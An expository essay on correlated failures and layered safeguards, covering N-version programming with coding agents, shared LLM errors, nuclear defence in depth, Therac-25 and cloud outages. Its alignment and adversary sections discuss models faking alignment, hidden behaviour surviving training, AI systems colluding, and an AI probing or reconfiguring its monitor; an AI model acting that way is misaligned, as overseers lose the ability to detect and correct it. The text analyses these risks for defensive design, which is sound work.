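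Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which could make programs fail together even if their programmers never communicated. They did not blame the specification, which other researchers had already used and debugged. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that every program has an even chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two given programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. Voting among three such programs would not reduce the failure rate, because a majority of them would also fail on half of the hard inputs.

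The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson said that N-version programming might still be worthwhile, but that engineers who assume the versions fail independently will overestimate its reliability. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of inaccuracies. According to The Shape of Code, later experiments also found shared faults, in varying proportions.

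Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that redundant components fail independently at the very high levels of reliability the most critical systems need. An engineer would have to run enough cases to see joint failures that should almost never happen.

### The 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

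Cost was another obstacle to N-version programming, because five programs cost about five times as much as one. Coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run software, have made extra versions cheap, so *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students.

They gave the original specification, word for word, to five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The systems used 23 models between them, and each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening of 200 cases. Only four of the 21 failures were due to wrong answers, and in most the agent had not produced the requested program. The researchers then ran the surviving programs on a million cases.

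| Result over one million cases | 1986, students | 2026, coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents did not fail independently. Their joint failures were nearly four times as common as chance would predict, compared with ten times for the students. The lower ratio does not mean that agents are more independent than students, because a single very bad program accounts for most of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. By the same formula, the other 47 programs would fail together only about 30 times.

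Ron and colleagues compared pairs of faulty programs, with each program in a pair coming from a different agent system. In 87 of the 158 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language did not help much either.

Most of the errors came from two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program wrongly reports that they do not fit. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explains a smaller problem with angles, where the wording allowed two readings that give slightly different results after rounding. But the circle mistake looks more like a misconception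 about geometry, much like the students' mistake about straight lines.

Ron and colleagues then tested whether voting helps despite the shared faults, using every possible group of three programs. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, and the worst single program 10,469 times. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

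The averages slightly overstate the benefit of voting. Without the one very bad program, the others failed about 173 times on average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. This is a real benefit, but a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of its three programs share. The worst 5% of groups each failed 419 times, no matter which models had written their programs.

### Better than the average or better than the best

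Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they put the rest into groups of three and five and had each group vote. A group succeeded only if its majority was right on every test for the problem.

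The average program solved its problem 88% of the time. With voting, groups of three succeeded 90% of the time and groups of five 91%. The researchers then calculated what share of the gain expected from independent failures the groups achieved. For example, if voting would have raised success from 80% to 90% with independent failures but actually raised it to 84%, the share would be 0.4. The actual shares were 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so the larger groups did about as well on this measure.

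Mixing models helped most. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for groups that mixed models. Mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompts hardly mattered, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Among pairs of models, the pair whose failures overlapped least achieved 0.59 of the possible gain, while one pair of weak models did worse with five votes than a single program did on average.

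Even so, no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems by voting, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size. The flaw caused failures on different inputs in different programs, so an engineer who looked only at test results would have overestimated the programs' diversity.

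The two 2026 papers seem to disagree mostly because they make different comparisons. Ron and colleagues find that a vote beats the average program, and Nogueira and colleagues also find this improvement. But Nogueira and colleagues also compare the vote with the best model and find that the vote does not beat it. The same is true of the missile program, where 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so no group of three could have improved on them.

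Which comparison matters depends on whether the buyer can identify the best option, which can be difficult. A program that fails 419 times in a million cases has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the screening could hardly distinguish it from a perfect one. Ron and colleagues could tell the programs apart only because they had a reference program that gave the right answers, and a buyer with such a program would have little need for the others. Voting is therefore best seen as protection against choosing a bad option. A developer with good evidence that one model is better at the task should start with that model.

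Neither study settles how well voting would work in a large product. Ron and colleagues used one problem, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. Nogueira and colleagues used many problems but left out the largest models, and some of their models' training data may have included the problems. They argue that programs are more likely to fail independently on short, clearly specified problems, because ambiguous requirements in real software would give programs more ways to fail together. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

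### Models that make the same mistakes

Many uses of AI rely on a second model to check the first, and few involve programs that vote. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often models make the same mistakes on general questions. They used 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

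Two good models will agree most of the time because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM, where each question has three wrong answers, random choices would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

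Models were more likely to agree on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even after the researchers accounted for these other factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, so a buyer who chose them for diversity would have got almost none, even though neither company had announced any connection between the models.

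The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would appear to share a mistake. Such errors in the key might explain part of the extra agreement among accurate models, but could hardly explain the near-perfect match between particular pairs.

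It is also unclear whether better models share more failures or fewer. Kim and colleagues think that models are converging as they improve. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models than weak models' failures did, probably because stronger models avoided the simple errors that weak ones share. The two teams studied different tasks and used different measures: Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test, whether or not they failed in the same way, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. To know whether two models make a good pair, a developer will have to test that pair on the intended task.

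Shared mistakes matter most when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. It also marked down more accurate models when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong.

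A nurse who doubts a triage tool's ranking and asks an assistant that runs on a similar model is in this position. Suppose the tool is wrong about one patient in a hundred and the assistant about one in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about one patient in a thousand. But if the assistant is wrong about half of the patients the tool gets wrong, both are wrong about one in two hundred. The hospital can't tell this from the assistant's overall accuracy. It would have to collect cases the tool is known to have misjudged and count how many the assistant also gets wrong.

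Knight and Leveson pointed out in 1986 that hardware engineers look for causes that could disable several units at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their designs different. For a triage tool, these causes might include a shared model, a shared specification or a shared patient record. Adding a second model from another company removes only the shared model. A nurse who checks the patient in person depends on none of the three, which is one reason to combine different kinds of safeguard instead of adding more of the same kind.

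## Layers of protection and how they fail together

Defence in depth means placing several different safeguards between a hazard and a loss. Each layer has its own job and deals with whatever got past the layers before it, unlike a spare server, which does the same job as the one it replaces. Engineers hope that layers working in different ways will also have different weaknesses.

### Five levels in a nuclear plant

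Nuclear engineers began with physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public, such as the metal tubes that hold the fuel and the building that contains the reactor. But an accident can damage these barriers. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains how engineers added levels of defence to protect the barriers. If one level fails, the next takes over. This table lists the five levels, with rough equivalents for the hospital's triage tool.

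| Level | Purpose | Nuclear plant | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction | Testing the tool on local patients before using it |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Control and protection systems, surveillance | An alarm if a rank does not fit the vital signs |
| 3 | Control accidents the designers planned for | Safety systems, accident procedures | Switching to ranks based on vital signs alone |
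| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional measures, accident management | Sorting patients by hand with staff from other wards |
| 5 | Limit harm outside the plant | Off-site emergency response | Diverting ambulances, recalling patients sent home |

Prevention comes first because a plant generally performs worse once it departs from normal conditions, which makes later measures less predictable. The advisers also say that having several levels of protection does not justify running a plant with one missing. A hospital would break this rule if it switched off its alarm because it expected nurses to catch any mistakes.

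The levels also need to be independent, so that a failure at one does not weaken the next. The advisers warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could start an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. One way to reduce this danger is to keep duplicate safety systems in separate fire zones. Independent levels are not feasible against some events, such as the sudden failure of the vessel around the core. Engineers instead rely on precautions like better materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins for these events.

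Fifteen years later, a flood caused what the advisers had feared. Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* describes how the Japanese plant's reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The earthquake brought down the outside power lines, but the plant responded as designed. Then the tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded the diesel generators that supplied emergency power, some of the batteries, and systems that the operators needed to monitor the reactors. Without power or cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

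The levels of protection shared a low-lying site, and the same mistaken assumption weakened both prevention and response. Operators, regulators and the government had all assumed that such an accident was unthinkable, so planners gave too little weight to past tsunamis and operators had too little training in managing a severe accident.

In 2024, the IAEA's advisers revisited the five levels of defence in *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*. They still considered the levels valid, but said that plants needed more independence and diversity between them, and better ways to limit an accident's consequences. They were especially concerned about sites with several small reactors, which might share a control room. If the safety analysis assumes that only one reactor fails at a time, a flood that disables several could have far worse consequences than the analysis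 allows for. A regulator would make a similar mistake by approving an AI triage tool on the assumption that only one hospital's copy will fail at a time.

### Holes that line up

The best-known picture of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model of British psychologist James Reason. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The holes move because staff come and go and equipment breaks and gets repaired. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how the model took shape over about ten years, with direct influence from the engineer John Wreathall and amid debates with researchers such as Perrow.

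In *Human error*, Reason (2000) tried to change how people explain accidents by contrasting a "person approach", which blames the forgetfulness or inattention of nurses and doctors, with a "system approach". In his terms, active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and latent conditions are weaknesses that come from how others designed or managed the system. RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, gives understaffing and inadequate equipment as examples of latent conditions.

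Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues divide these causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and the organisation. Suppose a nurse commits an unsafe act by accepting the triage tool's wrong rank for the feverish man without looking at him. The precondition is a crowded waiting room, and the supervisory factor is a manager who left the shift one nurse short. At the organisational level, the purchasing department ordered Fahrenheit thermometers without telling the tool's vendor.

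A latent condition can make holes in several slices at once, which people may miss if they take the picture to mean that holes line up only by chance. For example, a staffing decision that leaves the department short of nurses weakens three safeguards that the hospital may count separately, because nobody has time to question the tool's rankings, read the alarms or practise sorting patients by hand.

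### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, delivered six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The machine treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. Making X-rays required about a hundred times as much beam current, because the metal cone that evened out the X-ray beam also absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the machine fired the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

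An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such errors. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all the hardware safeguards. The Therac-20's software had related faults, but nobody recognised them until after the Therac-25 accidents because the older machine's interlocks had prevented any injuries. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore not good evidence that its software was safe.

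AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the figure.

The operator was supposed to provide another layer of protection. When the machine paused treatment, she could press the "P" key to proceed, up to five times before it required a full reset. The error messages were cryptic, and some consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most malfunctions did not involve patient safety, and operators came to press "P" routinely.

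In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" to continue, and the machine stopped again in the same way. After the fifth pause it suspended treatment, and a hospital technician found nothing wrong. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The operator had followed standard procedure, but she was relying on the machine's own display, so her check was not independent of the fault.

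AECL could not reproduce the problem but suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It changed the switch arrangement and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one at the time. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to suspend treatment, but AECL only cut the number of retries from five to three. Four more overdoses followed the consultant's report. The machines did not get hardware safeguards against software errors until after a recall in 1987.

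Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Engineers should therefore check what controls a backup before counting it as a separate layer. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argued in a 2026 Military Times essay about AI that a person who only approves a machine's actions is not a safeguard.

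### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The protection that several layers provide depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose a dangerous error must pass three layers, each of which misses 10% of such errors. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the errors, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that each layer still misses 10% overall, but that a shared cause, such as a wrong entry in the patient's record, defeats all three in 2% of cases. In the other 98%, each layer misses about 8.2% of errors independently, which keeps its overall rate at 10%. The probability that all three miss an error is then

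0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2%. This is twenty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, as in the beta-factor model.

A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the total risk from 2.05% to only 2.00%. Halving the risk from the shared cause would reduce the total to about 1.05%. A fourth layer that also missed 10% of errors, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the total from 2.05% to 0.2%.

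As with the triage tool and the nurse's assistant, the hospital could not discover this by testing each layer separately. Three layers that each miss 10% of errors might together miss anywhere from none to 10% of them, depending on how much their misses overlap.

### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

AI developers have adopted the language of defence in depth. Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. But Dung and Mai, who compare seven alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025; published in conference proceedings in 2026), point out that the approach works only if the layers fail under different conditions.

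Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model rates the answers using principles that people wrote. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

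The other four differ more from each other. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined result, and the process repeats. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, stating its uncertainty, but would not pursue goals of its own.

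Dung and Mai then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not bear the cost of safety | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Amplification |
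| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Amplification, Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

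The paper's table and text disagree about Scientist AI on capabilities and about amplification on pretence and collusion, so those three entries are under "Unclear".

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three easiest techniques to adopt, and they have almost the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail under the same six conditions. Human feedback fails under all of these except collusion, and that is only because people provide the ratings. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap to the shared training process. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which several standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden bad behaviour from a model.

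Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three techniques is very risky. They think researchers should often choose a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of the rest. The earlier arithmetic supports this. Adding a fourth layer that missed 30% of errors would cut the risk from about 2% to 0.6% if its misses were unrelated to those of the other layers, while the layer that missed only 10% but had the shared weakness barely reduced the risk.

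They see particular promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each appears to cover most of the other's weaknesses. According to their table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both clearly fail. They therefore want more research on adding debate to ordinary training, and on generalisation, because dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques. They suggest public funding for Scientist AI and amplification, because companies racing each other are unlikely to pay for methods that may produce less capable systems. They consider Scientist AI the more practical of the two because it does not depend on human annotations. They also argue that developers should proceed more cautiously if all the available techniques turn out to be highly correlated.

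Cost is a different kind of weakness from the other six because developers will leave out a technique that is too expensive, however well it would complement other techniques.

The table records what Dung and Mai inferred from the literature, and they call their reasoning "highly exploratory and uncertain". They did not measure how often the techniques fail together or estimate how likely each condition is, so counting the entries cannot show which combination is safest. The comparison may also favour techniques that developers have hardly used. Researchers have had many chances to find flaws in human feedback because it is widely used, whereas Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained through amplification and no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, which they expect to be valuable layers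 because these measures work so differently.

### Whether more layers can make people less safe

Scott Sagan, whose study of nuclear weapons accidents supported Perrow, objects more generally to adding safeguards. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argues that more guards might reduce security, for three reasons. An extra safeguard makes the system more complex and may introduce a fault that disables the others, as the added piece of zirconium did at the Fermi reactor. People may also do less if they expect someone else to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. And managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks, which he calls overcompensation.

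The Therac-25 accidents offer some support for this last concern. An operator involved in one of them testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Shirking could occur with the triage tool if the vendor tolerated more wrong ranks because nurses review them, while the nurses assumed that the vendor's monitor had already caught the serious ones.

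In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three hypotheses by simulating a generic security system as it gained more guards. The results supported two of them, including the danger of common-cause failures. But the results depend on the simulation's assumptions about people, and real guards may behave differently.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted much of the argument. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, he added other ways a larger force could do harm, such as weakening the guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. But he argued that such arguments prove only that the size of the force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Sagan acknowledged this.

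Bunn's reply seems right for AI too. Sagan gives good reasons to ask how a new layer will affect the existing ones, but he does not show that having the fewest layers is safest. The hospital could assign each layer to one named person and use past cases to measure how well each layer works with the others switched off, so that no patient is at risk. It could also keep the existing layers just as strict when it adds a new one, in keeping with the IAEA advisers' rule about missing levels.

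### Opponents who look for the gaps

The arithmetic above assumes that errors arise without regard to the defences, as a wrong temperature reading does. But a thief, a hostile government or an AI system working against its overseers might study each layer and look for its weakest point.

A three-digit combination lock has a thousand possible settings, but if it clicks whenever one digit is right, a thief needs at most thirty tries. Layers of protection have the same weakness if attackers can tell when they have beaten each one, because the difficulties of the layers then add instead of multiplying. Some critics conclude that a stack of weak layers offers little protection against a capable opponent, who can get through all of them with only slightly more effort than it takes to get through one. They would prefer one very strong layer, backed by an argument for its safety that others can check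 step by step.

That would be the better choice if anyone had such a layer. Dung and Mai quote the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". Methods may improve, but they will still depend on people who write code and on devices that can break. The lock comparison also leaves out that each weak layer slows the opponent and that a failed attempt can alert the defenders. A lock that shuts after three wrong tries and calls a guard who responds is much harder to defeat than one that allows unlimited guesses.

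The objection does change what designers should mean by independence. Two layers that rarely fail on the same cases may be independent enough against random faults, but against an opponent, designers also have to ask whether someone who gets past one layer can use it to learn about the next one or switch it off. The independence of a second AI model that monitors the first is doubtful if the two might collude or if the first can change the monitor's settings. A mechanical limit on the flow of a hospital's drug pump is cruder than either model, but it protects the patient from both faulty and hostile AI agents as long as they can't alter it.

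## Containing failures and restoring service

Even well-designed layers let some failures through. The damage then depends on how far a failure spreads and how long people take to restore service.

### How one failure becomes many

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of people each patient infects, and engineers can describe a cascade of failures in the same way. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

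1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The cascade may still die out early by chance, but it can also spread through the whole system.

Suppose six other agents in the hospital group read each wrong entry in the shared record, and each agent has a 15% chance of acting on it and adding a wrong entry of its own. R is then 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and one mistake leads to ten wrong entries on average. If only three agents can read each entry, R falls to 0.45 and the average total falls below two. Halving the chance that an agent acts on a wrong entry would have the same effect.

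Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. In a standard random model with R at 0.9, about 40% of cascades end with the first failure, and about 2% involve more than a hundred failures. A hospital that has seen only small cascades therefore can't conclude that R is low. The formula also assumes that R is constant and that failures spread independently. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies epidemic models to AI agents, notes that shared causes and repeated contacts can shift the threshold, so operators have to estimate R for each deployment.

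### Measures that slow the spread

Dividing a system into isolated compartments reduces the number of places a failure can reach. A ship's bulkheads keep a leak in one part of the hull from flooding the rest. Similarly, a hospital group can run a separate copy of its records software in each hospital, but the hospitals then can't share spare computing capacity as easily.

Other measures make a failure less likely to spread through a connection the system needs. Suppose the triage tool requests each patient's history from the records system, and the records system slows down. Requests pile up until the tool stops working too. If the tool retries each failed request three times, it can send four times the normal load to an already slow system. A circuit breaker is software that counts failed requests and blocks further requests once there are too many failures. The tool can then rank patients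 by vital signs alone, which is a form of graceful degradation. After a short wait, the breaker lets a few requests through and restores the connection if they succeed.

A rate limit caps how many requests a system can make or actions it can take in a given time. This gives people more time to notice a mistake before it spreads, though it does not make any single action safer. Staged release applies the same idea to changes. Engineers install an update on a few machines, watch for problems, and then extend it to larger groups.

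Rollback and safe shutdown matter most after a failure. Rollback returns the system to an earlier version that worked, which can be much faster than finding and fixing the fault. Safe shutdown puts the system in a state where it can do no further harm, which stops the failure from spreading but also takes the service offline.

### Repair time and availability

Availability is the share of time for which a system is working:

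availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean repair time).

If a hospital's triage tool runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair, its availability is 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. Cutting the repair time to one hour raises this to 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. The hospital would then lose the tool for about 9 hours a year instead of 87. Without faster repairs, it would need a tool that runs for 10,000 hours between failures to get the same result.

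Repair time starts when the failure does, so it includes the time people take to notice it. In practice, though, a tool that gives wrong ranks without a warning counts as available until somebody complains. Availability also doesn't reflect when the downtime occurs or how many other services fail with the tool.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out the computers and databases that many websites and apps run on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. DynamoDB, a database used by customers and other AWS services, failed first.

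Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One AWS program regularly plans which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program, called the Enactor, apply those plans. Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the other Enactor deleted that plan because it was out of date. Computers could no longer find DynamoDB at its main regional address, and the software was left in a state that no Enactor could repair. AWS ran three Enactors for redundancy, but this fault could not have occurred with only one.

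Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am. But the failure had already spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2's management software must check in with each physical server every few minutes, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. During the outage, the software gradually lost its claim on many servers. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to reclaim them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines to clear the queues. EC2 regained its servers by 5:28 am.

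By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual computers started without working connections. Automatic health checks on the load balancers, which distribute traffic, sometimes failed even though the equipment was healthy. The system repeatedly took that equipment out of service and put it back when the next check succeeded. The extra work slowed the health checks, and this delay triggered an automatic safeguard that removed even more capacity. Engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 am.

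The original fault therefore lasted less than three hours, and most of the outage came from the recovery. Outside AWS, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

Some forms of containment worked. Virtual computers that were already running stayed up, and customers could still use copies of their DynamoDB tables kept in other regions. AWS's customer support site also switched to another region as planned. Its designers had set it to bypass an account-checking system if that system did not respond, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

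AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, and to limit incoming work according to queue length. An outage of this length once a year would still leave availability at 99.8%.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which watches for attacks on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon crashed more than eight million Windows devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

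CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between Falcon and its update template. Updates of this kind filled in 21 fields to specify what Falcon should look for, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The fault caused no crashes for months because every earlier update accepted any value in the last field. The July update required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. A checking program had approved the update, but it relied on the same wrong definition of the template, so it was not an independent safeguard.

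CrowdStrike already released Falcon's program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the July update counted as "content" rather than code. The company did not stage content updates, which were meant to respond quickly to new threats.

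A single release crashed each computer directly and the failure did not spread between them, so stronger barriers between computers would have made no difference. If the release had gone to 1% of those computers first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. A short pause before sending it to the rest would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, because the crash came the next time Falcon examined communication between programs.

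CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that crashed whenever they started couldn't download a correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

The company now releases content in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive it. Computers in the last stage will wait longer for protection against new attacks, which seems a reasonable trade-off. But staging works best against faults that cause problems quickly. The mismatch, for example, had caused no crashes during the staged release of Falcon's code in February.

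### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. Netflix made the practice well known in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours. Engineers call such experiments on live systems chaos engineering. They choose a measure of normal service, predict that it will stay steady, cause a fault in a small part of the system, and stop if the measure drops too far. A hospital should not experiment on patients in its queue, but it could run past cases through a copy of the triage system and cause faults there.

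These experiments can expose a spare that doesn't start, an alarm that reaches nobody, or a dependency missing from the plans. They can also test recovery, where AWS lost most of its time. The company is now building tests of the EC2 recovery process that collapsed.

But engineers can inject only the faults they think of. Falcon's program code had passed stress tests with fault injection as part of its certification for Windows. Those tests used the update files that existed at the time, none of which required a 21st value. Testing faults one at a time also reveals little about combinations of faults.

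Fault injection also cannot easily show that a system is safe enough. If a system survives 300 randomly chosen faults, engineers can be 95% confident that it would survive at least 99% of faults of that kind. A hospital with thousands of faults a year could still have dozens of failures, and the real faults may differ in kind from those tested.

### Measured errors among AI agents

Researchers have begun to use fault injection on groups of AI agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six arrangements of agents that answered questions together, including a chain, a debate and a hierarchy. They ran each question with and without the planted error, measured how much each agent's output changed, and used these measurements to predict how strongly the whole group would respond. Across test conditions, the predicted and actual rankings had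 a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a method that left out the individual agents.

The predictions also helped with repair. When the researchers gave retrieved evidence to the agent their method had singled out, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and the agents processed 16% more text. The experiments covered question answering with three models from one family. AI models also did the scoring, so the agents and the judge may have missed some of the same errors.

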